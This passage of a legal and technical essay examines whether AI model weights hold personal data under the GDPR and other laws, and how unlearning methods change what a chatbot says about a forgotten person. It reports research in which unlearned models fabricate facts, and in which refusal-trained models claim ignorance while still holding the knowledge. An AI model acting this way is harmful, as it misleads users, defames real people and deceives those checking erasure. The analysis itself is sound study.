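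For a language model, D would be the training data, A the training process, and A(D) the finished model. A(D′) would be a retrained reference, meaning a model trained from scratch without the removed data. Research on unlearning usually compares models against such a reference.

Suppose testers ask each version a hundred times when Lindqvist went bankrupt. The version trained with her notice gives the right year 70 times, and the other gives it three times. The gap shows that the first version's answers rely on the notice. But if both versions call her a physiotherapist about equally often, perhaps because the question mentions a clinic, that false answer is no evidence that the weights hold anything about her.

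The draft guidelines would therefore treat some invented answers more leniently than a literal reading of the 2024 opinion would. The physiotherapist answer counts against the model's anonymity if every output about a person in the training data counts, but not if an output must draw on that person's record to count. Like the statement about Connor, the answer may still be personal data even if the model is not. This is close to the division between model and output that Hamburg proposed in 2024, although the EDPB requires evidence for each model and Hamburg did not.

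A made-up claim can also depend on the record, as when a trace of the bankruptcy leads a model to accuse Lindqvist of fraud. A model trained with the notice might make that accusation 40 times in 100, and a model trained without it only twice. The false accusation then relies on true data. But the EDPB also wants techniques for identifying people to produce results accurate and reliable enough to distinguish someone and treat them differently. The draft does not address a false accusation, which is inaccurate but would certainly make people treat Lindqvist differently.

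In another of its examples, an analyst infers the salaries of all the employees in a large organisation, gets one right, and cannot tell which. This does not breach the criterion. A developer might argue that a model which mixes true facts with inventions likewise leaves users unable to tell what is true. The argument would be weak if the true answer came up far more often than any other, or if the user could check it elsewhere.

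Training a second large model for every erasure request would be far too expensive. Under the guidelines, the company can instead trace how the model arrived at an inference, or show that the inference could have come from general knowledge. The EDPB considers tracing the ideal method but accepts that opaque automated processing may make it impossible.

The draft also weakens Hamburg's argument about effort. The EDPB considers that the time and cost of running existing identification techniques are not generally prohibitive, and expects AI agents to reduce both further. It warns against relying on an attacker's lack of motive. A legal prohibition normally counts as a barrier, but an authority can disregard it if there is evidence that the people concerned would break the law anyway.

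### The proposal to change the definition

The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would have changed the GDPR's definition of personal data to depend on who holds the information. Information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means it was reasonably likely to use. It would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient could identify the person. This second rule departs from the EDPB's reading of *SRB*, under which passing data to such a recipient makes the data personal for the sender too. In its annual report, HmbBfDI called the new definition too fundamental for a package meant to reduce bureaucracy.

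The amendment is not law, and the member states want to keep the existing definition. For now, *SRB* and the current text of the GDPR apply to trained models.

Another part of the Commission's proposal was based on the assumption that models can contain personal data. This provision covered sensitive data, such as health information, that remain in a training set or a model despite efforts to keep them out. The developer would have to remove the data or, if that took disproportionate effort, prevent the model from using them to produce outputs and protect them from disclosure. A bankruptcy is not sensitive data in this sense, so the provision would not have covered Lindqvist's notice.

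### Do the copyright rulings help?

In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a trained model contains the works it learned from. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, which concerned the image generator Stable Diffusion, the High Court in London held on 4 November that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works". The judge found that training had altered the weights, but that the resulting weights were the product of learned patterns. In December she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

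A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced nine song lyrics almost word for word in response to simple prompts. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* (2025), the court compared the model with an MP3 file, which is also not an exact copy of the music. In the headline of its article on the judgment, DFN (2026), Germany's national research network, wrote that what comes out of the model must also be in it.

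The law firm Simmons & Simmons found the Munich ruling unconvincing. It argued that an output depends on the user's prompt as well as on the training, and that a model works with probabilities, whereas an MP3 player always reconstructs the same song. The firm commented on the day of the ruling, before the court's full reasons were available. Förster (2026) notes that some legal scholars have agreed with the court. An appeal was pending in April 2026.

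The CJEU may soon rule on AI and copyright in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, a Hungarian publisher's claim over Google's Gemini chatbot. Advocate General Szpunar (2026) advised the Court on the case on 3 November. He discusses "the trained model in itself" as part of a wider analysis, which finds that using protected works for training involves acts of reproduction. But he considers the questions about training hypothetical and inadmissible, because nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on the publisher's articles. He also warns that some of his views on them are provisional. The Court need not follow him, and if it agrees that the questions are inadmissible, it will not rule on the trained model.

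Even a clear copyright ruling would be an uncertain guide to data protection. Copyright protects an author's expression but not the underlying facts, whereas the GDPR covers any information that relates to an identifiable person. A model could lose every phrase of Lindqvist's notice and still link her name with bankruptcy. The reasoning in *Getty* might then apply, because the model would hold no copy of the notice, but the information about her would remain.

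The Munich ruling is also hard to apply to personal data. A model would not produce a whole song lyric by chance, so near-verbatim output is strong evidence that it has memorised the lyric. But a model that correctly says a dentist once went bankrupt may have guessed. Popular lyrics also appear on many websites, which makes memorisation more likely, while a private person's bankruptcy may appear on only one.

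### California, US federal enforcement and China

California addressed the storage question by statute. AB 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information". Under this wording, it is enough that a system can output the information, even if nobody can locate it in the weights.

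However, the right to delete in the same Act is narrower than Article 17. It covers only information that a business collected from the consumer, and the Act excludes much publicly available information, including lawfully available government records. A Californian dentist whose bankruptcy notice a company had scraped from a court website would probably fail on both counts. She would have a better claim if she had told a chatbot about her bankruptcy and the company had trained a model on the conversation.

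The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, has made companies delete models without having to show that anyone's data remained inside them. In *Everalbum* (2021), it alleged that a photo-storage company had misled users about face recognition and kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts. The settlement required the company to delete those photos and any face-recognition models or algorithms it developed with users' photos. In 2022, WW (formerly Weight Watchers) and its subsidiary Kurbo settled claims that their weight-loss app had collected children's data without proper parental consent. They paid $1.5 million and agreed to destroy algorithms derived from the data.

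These orders rest on the principle that a company should not keep what it built from data it had no right to use, which avoids the dispute about tokens and extraction. But both orders were settlements that bound only the companies concerned, and neither case involved a general-purpose language model. An individual cannot demand such an order. The principle also would not apply if a company had obtained the data lawfully and later had to delete them, for example because someone objected.

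Article 47 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires an organisation to delete personal information in several cases, including when it no longer needs the information, the person withdraws consent or the processing was unlawful. If deletion is technically hard, the organisation must stop all processing except storage and necessary security measures.

A developer could rely on this exception to leave its weights unchanged, but it is less clear which uses of the model it would have to stop. If the weights contain a person's information, arguably every answer the model produces uses that information, even an answer on an unrelated subject. Read that way, the article would require the developer to switch off the model, which would make the exception useless. A more plausible reading is that the developer must stop using the model to produce information about that person.

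### What each answer means for the chatbot's replies

If Hamburg's 2024 thesis were correct, Lindqvist's rights over the chatbot would cover only its inputs and outputs. She could demand the correction or erasure of a reply that falsely says she was convicted of fraud, but the company would not have to change the weights that produced it. The next user might receive the same accusation in different words. For her request to have any lasting effect, the company would need a control in the system around the model.

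Under the EDPB's 2024 opinion, the company may also have to remove the notice's traces from the weights. That does not determine what the model outputs afterwards, and a false answer could be evidence that the model is not anonymous. The safest reply for the company would be that it has no information about her. The draft guidelines treat the physiotherapist answer more leniently if a model that never saw the notice would give it just as often. Even then, the company could use this argument to defend only the model, and would still be responsible for the reply.

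California's definition covers an AI system because it can output personal information, so the system's replies matter. AB 1008 does not specify whether a false statement about a real person counts as personal information. If false statements count, a company could remove every true fact about someone and still have a system that falls under the Act.

An FTC order to delete a model stops that model's output, but it does not ensure that a replacement will be accurate about the same people. A model retrained without their data may contain less information about them and therefore generate more false statements.

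China's rule has the most direct effect on replies when the data stay in the weights, because it lets the company store the information but not use it to answer, so a refusal would comply. An invented answer might fall outside Article 47 if it used nothing the company held about the person, but another provision of the same law requires organisations to avoid harming people through inaccurate personal information.

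## What does a model say about a person it has been made to forget?

Suppose a regulator orders the AI company to remove Marta Lindqvist's bankruptcy from its model's weights. Engineers can attempt this in several ways, and their choice affects what the chatbot says about her. Some methods tend to make the model produce garbled text, while others tend to make it invent a fluent answer. One method deliberately teaches it something false. A model trained to refuse may stop refusing when the user asks again. The usual measure of success compares the model with one that never saw the bankruptcy notice, which does little to discourage invention because that model may guess too.

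### Retraining without the notice

The most thorough method is to retrain the model from scratch without the notice. In *SoK*, a survey of privacy technologies, Oualha (2025) considers this impractical for large language models because training can take months.

The survey also describes a shortcut called SISA (sharding, isolation, slicing and aggregation). The developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains a smaller model on each, and combines their answers, for example by majority vote. If Lindqvist's notice is in one shard, the developer retrains only that shard's model, starting from a copy saved before the notice came in. The developer has to plan for this before training, because a single model already trained on all the data cannot be split up afterwards.

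The retrained reference still serves as the yardstick for other methods. Cong, Song and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Remain After Forgetting?*, write the goal as

p_unlearned(y | q) = p_R(y | q)

For every question, the unlearned model should give each possible answer the same probability as the retrained reference does, whether or not the answer is true. If the retrained reference would call Lindqvist a physiotherapist one time in five, a perfectly unlearned model should do so just as often.

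### The objective behind most unlearning methods

Most methods take the existing model and train it a little further. The engineers prepare a forget set, containing the material to remove, and a retain set, containing a sample of what the model should keep. Gu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearners Can Lie*, give the common form of the objective:

L(θ) = E_F[ℓ_f(x, y; θ)] + λ · E_R[ℓ_r(x, y; θ)]

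θ stands for the model's weights, x for a question and y for its answer. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The forget loss ℓ_f measures how far the model is from the behaviour the engineers want on the forget set. The retain loss ℓ_r rises if the model starts getting other things wrong, and λ sets how much the retain loss counts towards the total. Training adjusts θ to minimise that total. The methods differ mainly in the forget loss, which also shapes the answer a user sees.

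### Gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation

Ordinary training raises the probability π_θ(y | x) that the model gives to the right answer. Gradient ascent lowers it, which amounts to using the forget loss

ℓ_f = log π_θ(y | x)

This logarithm has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss further by pushing the probability closer to zero. It therefore keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the old answer. The same weights also help to produce many unrelated sentences, so those get worse too.

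A model made to forget a person typically produces garbled text when asked about them. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) tested gradient ascent and three related methods on facts about fictitious authors. The models began to produce gibberish after only two passes through the data they were meant to forget. When asked about an author's literary future, one model gave a reply that trailed off into "running running running".

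Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, tries to prevent this by comparing the model with a frozen copy of itself from before unlearning, π_0:

ℓ_f = (2/β) · log(1 + (π_θ(y | x) / π_0(y | x))^β)

β is a constant that the engineers choose. Once the old answer has become much less likely than it was in the frozen copy, the ratio is close to zero, the loss flattens out, and the push weakens. Spracklen, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, credit NPO with making unlearning more stable for this reason.

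NPO doesn't always leave a model stable. Gu and colleagues tested an NPO model that got only 53 questions right on a general-knowledge test, compared with 1,591 for the original, and could no longer follow instructions at all. They argue that NPO's loss is unbounded, like that of gradient ascent, but the formula doesn't support this. The collapse probably has another cause, such as how long or how hard the developers trained the model.

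Cong and colleagues got more readable text from NPO, but its answers stayed closer to the facts the model was supposed to forget. They had another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rate answers from 0 to 5 for naturalness and for distance from the forgotten fact. Gradient ascent with a retain loss scored 1.2 for naturalness and 4.5 for distance, whereas NPO scored 4.0 and 2.8. When they asked the NPO model to name a leadership writer born in Taipei on a certain date, it still gave the name of the author it had been trained to forget.

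### Randomising internal features

A method called RMU works inside the network. Between reading a question and choosing a word, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. RMU picks a layer l and a random direction u, and trains the model so that text from the forget set produces activations close to that direction:

ℓ_f = average over tokens t of ‖M_l(t; x) − c·u‖²

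M_l(t; x) is the activation for token t, and c sets the length of the random target. The later layers then receive little information about the topic.

RMU does not directly penalise any particular wording, so the model can usually still write fluent sentences. But nothing in the loss trains it to state that the information is missing, so it tends to fabricate. Gu and colleagues give the example of Vioxx, a painkiller its maker withdrew because of severe cardiovascular risks. When asked about the drug, a model trained with RMU invented a description, while one trained with NPO repeated abnormal tokens, which would at least alert the reader that something had gone wrong.

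After RMU, a model may still state the true fact rather than fabricate one, because RMU may fail to remove it. In the test by Cong and colleagues, the RMU model also named the Taipei-born author correctly, with a slight stutter.

### Training on refusals or on substitutes

Engineers can also choose the new answer themselves. For refusal training, they pair each question in the forget set with a reply such as "I don't know", drawn from a list of stock refusals, and train the model in the ordinary way:

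ℓ_f = −log π_θ(r | x)

Here r is the refusal, for which Maini and colleagues used 100 different wordings. The model learns to abstain on the training questions, but it may learn little more than a link between certain phrases and the words "I don't know". A user who rephrases the question, or asks it twice, may get past the refusal.

Replacing r with a false but plausible answer turns this into training on substitutes. Oualha describes a crude version in which engineers attach random wrong labels to the sensitive information and train on those for a while. The best-known example is *Who's Harry Potter?* (2023), in which Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich tried to remove the Harry Potter books from a language model. Gu and colleagues describe this method as replacing the forgotten facts with plausible alternatives. It relies on distinctive names and details in the material, so it does not extend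 easily to a broad subject such as biology.

A private person's record does have names and details of that kind, so an engineer could train the model on sentences in which Lindqvist is a physiotherapist who has never been in financial trouble. Unlike the inventions left by RMU, this falsehood would be deliberate, which may affect whether substitution is lawful. Gu and colleagues object to substitution because a fabricated answer is more likely to mislead the user than an admission of ignorance. Substitution also doesn't guarantee that the original facts are gone. Maini and colleagues cite later research that found the 2023 method had not completely removed information about Harry Potter.

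### How TOFU scores forgetting

It is hard to identify everything about a real person in a model's training data. Maini and colleagues avoided this problem by having GPT-4 write profiles of 200 invented authors, each with 20 questions and answers. They trained two small models, Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5, on the profiles, then tried to make them forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. As a reference, they trained the same starting models on only the remaining authors' profiles. They did not need to repeat the starting models' original training, because the invented authors had never appeared in it.

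The benchmark's main score is built on a truth ratio for each question about a forgotten author:

R = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(right answer | question)^(1/length)

The exponents keep long answers from looking unlikely just because they are long. One question is about which genre the fictitious Carmen Montenegro writes in. The right answer is historical fiction, and a wrong answer is the same sentence with the genre changed to romance. The ratio uses a paraphrase of the right answer so that a model can't do well just by avoiding the exact wording it was trained on. A model that still has the fact will usually give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong ones, which makes R small.

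The researchers calculate R for every question in the forget set, once with the unlearned model and once with the reference. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and its p-value is called forget quality. A value near 1 means the test detects no difference between the models, while a value below the usual threshold of 0.05 means they clearly differ.

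In 2024, no method scored above 0.01 for forget quality when the Llama model had to forget two authors. Some methods scored well on the larger forget sets, but they made the models unusable. The best methods now do far better. Cong and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.99 for several of them on the two-author task with the same Llama model.

A high forget-quality score needs careful interpretation. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) found that the score depends heavily on whether evaluators use the original wording of the reference answer or a paraphrase. The score also measures the probability the model assigns to a few sentences somebody else wrote, not what the model writes when it answers freely.

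### Why a perfect score allows invention

The retrained reference gets a forget quality of about 1.00 because it is the standard of comparison. Cong and colleagues printed some of its answers. When asked for a book by the fictitious Xin Lee Williams on the theme of *The Town That Drowned*, the original model gave the title from the author's profile, *The Village That Vanished*. The reference, which had never seen the profile, made up a title, *The Drowned Cathedral*, probably based on the one in the question.

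The reference also misnamed the leadership writer born in Taipei, answering Chien-Ming Li instead of Hsiao Yun-Hwa, the name in the profile. When the question described the same author as the child of a civil engineer, the reference answered Roshni Rahman. Its answers to a sample of 200 questions were mostly fluent and wrong, scoring 4.6 out of 5 for both naturalness and distance from the truth.

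These examples don't show how often a retrained model would invent facts about a real person. The researchers chose them as illustrations, and each question is worded as if an answer exists. TOFU may also encourage guessing. Its reference model has just been trained on thousands of confident answers about other authors, so it has learned to answer questions about authors confidently. A commercial chatbot with more training in abstention might say it had no information.

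But the examples are enough to show that forgetting and abstaining are different goals. This fits the bound that Kalai and colleagues proved for base models. A model could therefore do well in the EDPB's comparison between training with and without a person's data and still give false answers about Lindqvist.

Cong and colleagues take the reference as their target and accept the consequences. In their account, training a model to refuse is exactly right only when the retrained model would itself refuse. Their own method, EASE, tries to work out how much the forget set contributed to each possible next word and then subtracts it:

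ℓ_EASE = ℓ_D − β⁻·ℓ⁻ + β⁺·ℓ⁺

ℓ_D holds the scores that the original model gives to the possible next tokens. A small assistant model trained on the forget set and similar retained facts supplies ℓ⁻, the scores to subtract. A second assistant, trained only on the similar retained facts, supplies ℓ⁺, which restores what the subtraction should not have removed. The β values set the strength of each correction.

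In a comparison of truth ratios, EASE came closer to the reference than two competing methods, but a model treated with it can also invent facts. In one test, the researchers asked about a forgotten author's literary award and an unrelated fact about another author. The original model named the Prix Goncourt. After EASE was applied, the model misspelled the author's name and credited him with a "Mediterranean Fiction Prize" for a different book, but answered the unrelated question correctly. The researchers call the answer about the award a hallucination and count the whole reply as a good result, because it reveals nothing about the real award and gets the retained fact right.

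This is harmless for a fictitious novelist, but the scoring would be harder to defend if the subject were Lindqvist. Under its instructions, the AI judge gives 5 points to an answer whose meaning is completely different from the truth, so calling her a physiotherapist would probably score highly. EASE also makes its correction while the model is generating text and leaves the original weights unchanged, so any personal data they contained is still there.

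### How often unlearned models refuse

Gu and colleagues start from what a user needs. When a model is asked about something it was made to forget, they call its response dishonest if it confidently reconstructs the old knowledge, fabricates something in its place, or expresses uncertainty and then abandons it when the user rephrases or repeats the question. This definition covers the failures that matter to a person in Lindqvist's position, although "dishonest" is an odd word for a program that may have no intention to deceive.

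Their forget set came from WMDP-Bio, a benchmark of questions about dangerous biology, and most of their results concern Zephyr-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters. They first asked each model roughly 1,200 forgotten questions and measured how often it refused to answer or said it didn't know. If it refused, they asked whether it was really sure it didn't know, and told it to reply only yes or no. They counted a refusal as surviving if the model said yes or refused again.

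| Model | Refused at first | Still refused after the follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.85% | 1.53% |
| RMU | 1.36% | 0.19% |
| RMU, then refusal training | 63.41% | 26.17% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.86% | 45.42% |
| BLUR | 8.76% | 6.64% |
| BLUR, then ReVa | 64.31% | 63.00% |

RMU had removed much of the knowledge, yet the model refused slightly less often than before. The measured refusal rate of 1.36% may even be too high, because the program that detected refusals wrongly flagged about 2.3% of ordinary answers when the researchers checked it against an AI judge. The true rate could be close to zero.

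Adding refusal training to RMU produced many refusals, but in about six in ten of those cases the model stopped saying it didn't know when asked the follow-up question. This does not mean that it revealed the forgotten facts, which RMU had largely removed, but in a longer conversation it could invent an answer.

ReVa, the researchers' method, starts with a model already trained with RMU. They asked it 20 questions that nobody could answer, such as how many neurons a particular John Smith has in his brain, and averaged its activations from just before each reply to get a refusal direction, r. They then trained the model with nearly the same formula as RMU, but with r in place of the random direction u. The forgotten topics now produce the activations that normally come before the model says "I don't know".

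About three quarters of ReVa's refusals persisted through the follow-up. With BLUR, a variant of RMU designed to better preserve other knowledge, nearly all of them did. But the effect weakens as the conversation continues. In a separate test with rephrased questions, the refusal rate for the RMU version of ReVa fell from 63.98% in the first round to 25.49% in the fifth.

RMU needs to come before ReVa. A model given ReVa without RMU refused only about 2% of the questions. Refusal training on its own had a more worrying result, because it hid the knowledge without removing it. After this training, a second model, with 8 billion parameters, sometimes answered "I don't know" to open questions, but its accuracy on multiple-choice questions barely fell, from 71.09% to 70.70%.

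For Lindqvist, this is the reverse of the problem with RMU. A refusal-trained chatbot might respond that it has no information about her, yet still pick the right year in a multiple-choice question about when she went bankrupt. Her request would appear to have succeeded even though the information about her bankruptcy was still in the weights.

Some apparent refusals reflect an answer's position rather than its meaning. When the researchers added "I don't know" as a fifth option to multiple-choice questions, one NPO model chose it 71.01% of the time. When they replaced it with "I like the weather in California", the model chose that 71.12% of the time. It had learned to avoid the first four positions. In a further test that shuffled the options, the selection rates for gradient-ascent methods fell to about one in five, the rate expected from random guessing.

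These experiments tested knowledge of biology, so their percentages don't apply directly to facts about people. A model learns about a pathogen from thousands of documents, but may learn about a dentist's bankruptcy from only one. The models tested are also much smaller than the leading commercial chatbots. The distinction between removing a fact and teaching the model what to say without it probably still applies. If a developer only removes the fact, the model may well invent something in its place, and if the developer only teaches the model what to say, the fact may still be hidden in the model.

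### Teaching the model to look away from the facts

Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, try to do both in a single step with attention shifting, a method they tested on TOFU's fictitious people. Language models use a mechanism called attention to determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Attention shifting trains the model to give less weight to the tokens that carry facts. In a sentence about someone's father being a hairdresser, those are "father" and "hairdresser", while words such as "the" and "is" mostly hold the sentence together.

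To find those tokens, the researchers hide each one in turn and measure how the model's uncertainty about its prediction changes. If the change exceeds a threshold, they treat the token as important. For the forget set, they multiply the attention weight of each important token by (1 − λ), where λ is between 0 and 1, then rescale all the weights to add up to one. They train a small add-on to the network to reproduce this attention pattern. On the retain set, they train the same add-on to slightly increase the attention given to important tokens, to preserve other knowledge.

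They applied this to five TOFU authors and compared the result with several other methods, including ULD, which, like EASE, subtracts the scores of an assistant model trained on the forgotten facts. When asked where the fictitious Evelyn Desmet was born, the original model gave Brussels and ULD gave London. Gradient ascent with a retain loss produced a fragment about "a lonely survivor on a post-apocalyptic earth". Attention shifting produced "Nobody knows." That may also be false, but it would not harm Desmet.

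GPT-4 judged how many answers repeated the forgotten facts and how many were coherent but false. For attention shifting, both figures were 0%. The share of false answers rose to between 5% and 7% when the researchers rephrased the questions, altered them or added noise. A score of 0% for false answers can include garbled text as well as abstentions, because only coherent falsehoods count. In one example, the model began to give a date of birth and then produced garbled text.

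On forget quality, however, ULD scored 0.89 and attention shifting 0.17. ULD, which changed Desmet's birthplace to London, looked much more like the retrained reference than attention shifting, which declined to name a place. Tan and colleagues conclude that the score rests on a doubtful assumption, because a good model should differ from a retrained one if a refusal or a very short reply is the better answer.

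They have an interest in this argument, since their own method does badly on the usual score. But they also measured how often the forgotten words were absent from the model's five most likely next tokens. Attention shifting kept them out 97% of the time, while ULD, which was closer to the reference overall, did so only 47% of the time. This makes it hard to treat forget quality as evidence that a fact is gone, and even harder to treat it as evidence that the replies are safe.

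Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their method changes the model's behaviour but may leave traces of the facts inside it. Further training on the same material, for example, can sometimes recover suppressed knowledge. Their method also works best on tidy biographical text, and less well on scraped web pages full of menus, addresses and fragments.

### Forgetting only part of a person

All of these methods need a forget set, which somebody has to write. Lindqvist can point to her bankruptcy notice, but she can't see what else the model learned about her from other pages. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the request does not match what the model knows.

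Researchers trained a model on ten facts about each of 20 fictitious authors from the TOFU benchmark, then used gradient ascent to remove five facts per author. The model's average probability for the correct answers fell from 0.995 to 0.312 on the removed facts. On the other five, it fell only from 0.996 to 0.624, about the same drop as for authors not targeted for removal. The drop on those other facts was therefore general damage to the model, and the forgetting had not spread from one fact about a person to the others.

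When the researchers also asked the model to forget five facts per author that it had never learned, the training had nothing to remove for those facts and disrupted other knowledge instead. The probability of right answers about unrelated authors was 0.412 afterward, compared with 0.658 after the narrower request.

A partial removal could erase Lindqvist's bankruptcy from the model but leave the name, town and profession. Anthropic saw a model make up answers under similar conditions. Kim and colleagues measured how much their models forgot and retained, but they did not test whether the models made up answers, and their scores do not distinguish a refusal from a fabrication.

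The proposed remedy, a system called CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own answers. It prompts the model with only a person's name, breaks the reply into single facts, and asks follow-up questions about each. It then turns the facts into questions, has the model answer each one several times, and discards those whose answers contradict each other too much. Applying gradient ascent to the resulting forget set reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the forgotten facts from 0.979 to 0.374 on a scale from 0 to 1, while overlap for retained authors fell only from 0.981 to 0.847.

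Kim and colleagues keep a false claim in the forget set if the model generates it consistently, because users will continue to see it. If the company's chatbot output the claim that Lindqvist committed fraud every time, CONFS would mark the claim for removal even though no document contained it. But if the accusation changed from fraud in one answer to tax evasion in the next, the consistency check might discard both, and the model could go on generating such accusations.

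## Is an invented statement about a real person personal data that must be accurate?

If the company's chatbot falsely accuses Marta Lindqvist of fraud, the company's duties to have a legal basis and to be accurate apply only if the accusation is personal data. The CJEU has not decided whether a chatbot's invented statement is personal data, but in December 2025 it decided a closely related case about a false advertisement. Its reasoning suggests that both invented answers about Lindqvist are personal data.

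### False information and the definition

The GDPR defines personal data as "any information" relating to an identifiable person and does not require the information to be true. In *Nowak*, the CJEU read the phrase to include opinions and assessments as well as facts. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The exam script in *Nowak* met all three tests because the answers revealed what the candidate knew, the institute collected them to judge his fitness for the profession, and the result could decide whether he entered it.

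The answer that Lindqvist was convicted of fraud relates to her by its content, because it describes something she supposedly did, and by its effect, because it may lead patients to leave her. Calling her a physiotherapist also relates to her by its content. A reply that the model has no information about her differs because it describes the model, not Lindqvist.

The accuracy principle supports this reading, because it would be pointless if false information could never be personal data. But this shows only that some false statements qualify. A wrong address in a customer file is a failed attempt to record where someone lives, whereas nobody at the AI company was trying to record anything about a fraud conviction.

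The statement must also be about the right person. If another Marta Lindqvist works as a physiotherapist in Gothenburg, the answer may be a true statement about her. The surrounding details usually show which person is meant. If the user or the answer mentions the dentist's home town, most readers will assume the answer is about the dentist.

### A false advertisement about a real woman

*X v Russmedia Digital SRL, Inform Media Press SRL* (2025) is the best test of the view that false statements about a person are personal data. In August 2018 someone anonymously posted an advertisement on Russmedia's Romanian marketplace website that presented a woman as offering sexual services. It included her phone number and photographs of her, used without her consent. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), Russmedia removed the advertisement within an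 hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj awarded her €7,000. A second court found for Russmedia, which it regarded as a mere host, and the court hearing her further appeal asked the CJEU for guidance.

The Court treated the contents of the advertisement as personal data. It also classed the claim about the woman's sex life as sensitive data, which Article 9 protects more strictly, and held that such data remain sensitive even if they are untrue and harmful. This implies that false statements can be personal data.

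However, the judgment is weaker authority on the definition than it first appears. Paragraph 48 records that it was "common ground" that the information was personal data, so the Court did not have to address any argument that it wasn't. The photographs and the telephone number were also real, and would have been personal data whatever the surrounding text claimed. In an answer about Lindqvist, her name might be the only true element. This difference probably doesn't matter, because a name is the GDPR's first example of something that identifies a person, but the Court had no reason to consider the difference.

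The ruling is more useful on responsibility. Russmedia had not influenced the content of the advertisement and did not know that it was false. The Court still held that it was a joint controller with the advertiser, because it published advertisements for its own commercial purposes and set the conditions under which they appeared. It could not escape liability on the ground that someone else had determined the content. An AI company would find it even harder to deny responsibility for an answer about Lindqvist, because there is no outside author. A user who asks leading questions may bear some responsibility, but one who types "Who is Marta Lindqvist?" has supplied only a name.

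As controllers, Russmedia and the advertiser had to be able to show that the personal data in the advertisement were accurate. Before publishing advertisements, Russmedia also had to identify those containing sensitive data and refuse them unless the advertiser was the person concerned, had that person's explicit consent, or could rely on another exception.

It is uncertain how much of this applies to other services. Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, notes that the judgment relies on its specific facts, above all the presence of sensitive data, but that many other services have similar terms of use and also profit from users' content. The Court was worried about publication to every internet user and about copies that nobody could recall. A chatbot answers one person at a time, although it may give the same answer to thousands of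 people.

Data about a fraud conviction falls under Article 10 of the GDPR rather than the sensitive-data rules in Article 9. Article 10 normally allows processing of data about criminal convictions and offences only under official control or with specific legal authorisation. If a false claim about someone's sex life still counts as data about their sex life, a false conviction presumably still counts as conviction data. The CJEU has not ruled on this, but if it does count, an AI company would need to justify the accusation under Article 10 as well as defend its accuracy.

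### When the invention is a story

In *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* (October 2026), Per Meyerdierks, a partner at the law firm GSK Stockmann, and Marek Steffen Jansen question whether every invented statement about an identifiable person is personal data. They think it depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional.

Fiction makes this position attractive. Suppose a user asks for a short story in which a dentist called Marta Lindqvist robs a stagecoach in 1870. Readers learn nothing about the real dentist from it, and requiring it to be accurate would be absurd. It seems natural to conclude that the story isn't information about her.

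The answers Lindqvist is worried about are personal data on either view. When a user asked who she is, the chatbot replied in the style of a reference work that she is a physiotherapist or a convicted fraudster, and both replies appear factual. It doesn't matter that the model made them up, because the test depends on how the output appears.

The two views diverge on less clear-cut outputs, such as satire, role-play, or guesses about what someone might be like. A text's appearance can also change when it is copied. If the user posts one paragraph of a "fictional biography" without the label, new readers may take it as fact. This is not a contradiction, because after *SRB* the same information can have a different status for different organisations. But the developer would have to work out its duties from how the text looked in one particular context at one particular time.

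A simpler approach would be to treat the stagecoach story as personal data and judge its accuracy by its purpose, which is to entertain. The story would then not be inaccurate. The reasoning in *Nowak* favours this approach. The Irish regulator had objected that classifying exam scripts as personal data would bring rights of access and correction. The CJEU replied that those consequences could not affect the classification, and that leaving the scripts out of the definition would remove every other protection too, including the right to object. A woman who finds her full name in pornographic fiction might care a great deal about those other protections, even if no reader believes the plot.

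Fiction writers have a separate defence. In a July judgment on a Swedish case, the CJEU (2026) confirmed that member states must reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, and may exempt journalism and academic, artistic or literary expression from parts of the GDPR where necessary. But they cannot disapply the GDPR for other purposes, or leave people with only some other kind of legal action in place of its remedies. That would make it difficult for an AI company to argue that a false accusation is a matter for defamation law alone.

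### What accuracy means

Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, kept up to date. The controller must also take "every reasonable step" to erase or rectify without delay any data that are inaccurate, "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed".

The opening words read like a guarantee of accuracy, but the rest reads like a duty to make an effort. In *Russmedia*, the CJEU joined the two parts with the word "Thus", which suggests that a controller fulfils the duty by taking reasonable steps. A few paragraphs later, however, it required controllers to be able to show that the data themselves are accurate. An AI company cannot do that for each of the millions of sentences its chatbot produces. It could show how it tests the chatbot, when the chatbot abstains, and how quickly the company acts on complaints. It is unclear whether a court would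 accept this instead of proof that an answer was true.

Accuracy depends on what the data are for. In *Nowak*, the candidate's wrong answers were not inaccurate data, because the institute had collected them to find out what he knew, and the mistakes showed that. The Court said the data would be inaccurate if the scripts were mixed up and one candidate's answers were placed under another's name. This would be true however good the answers were.

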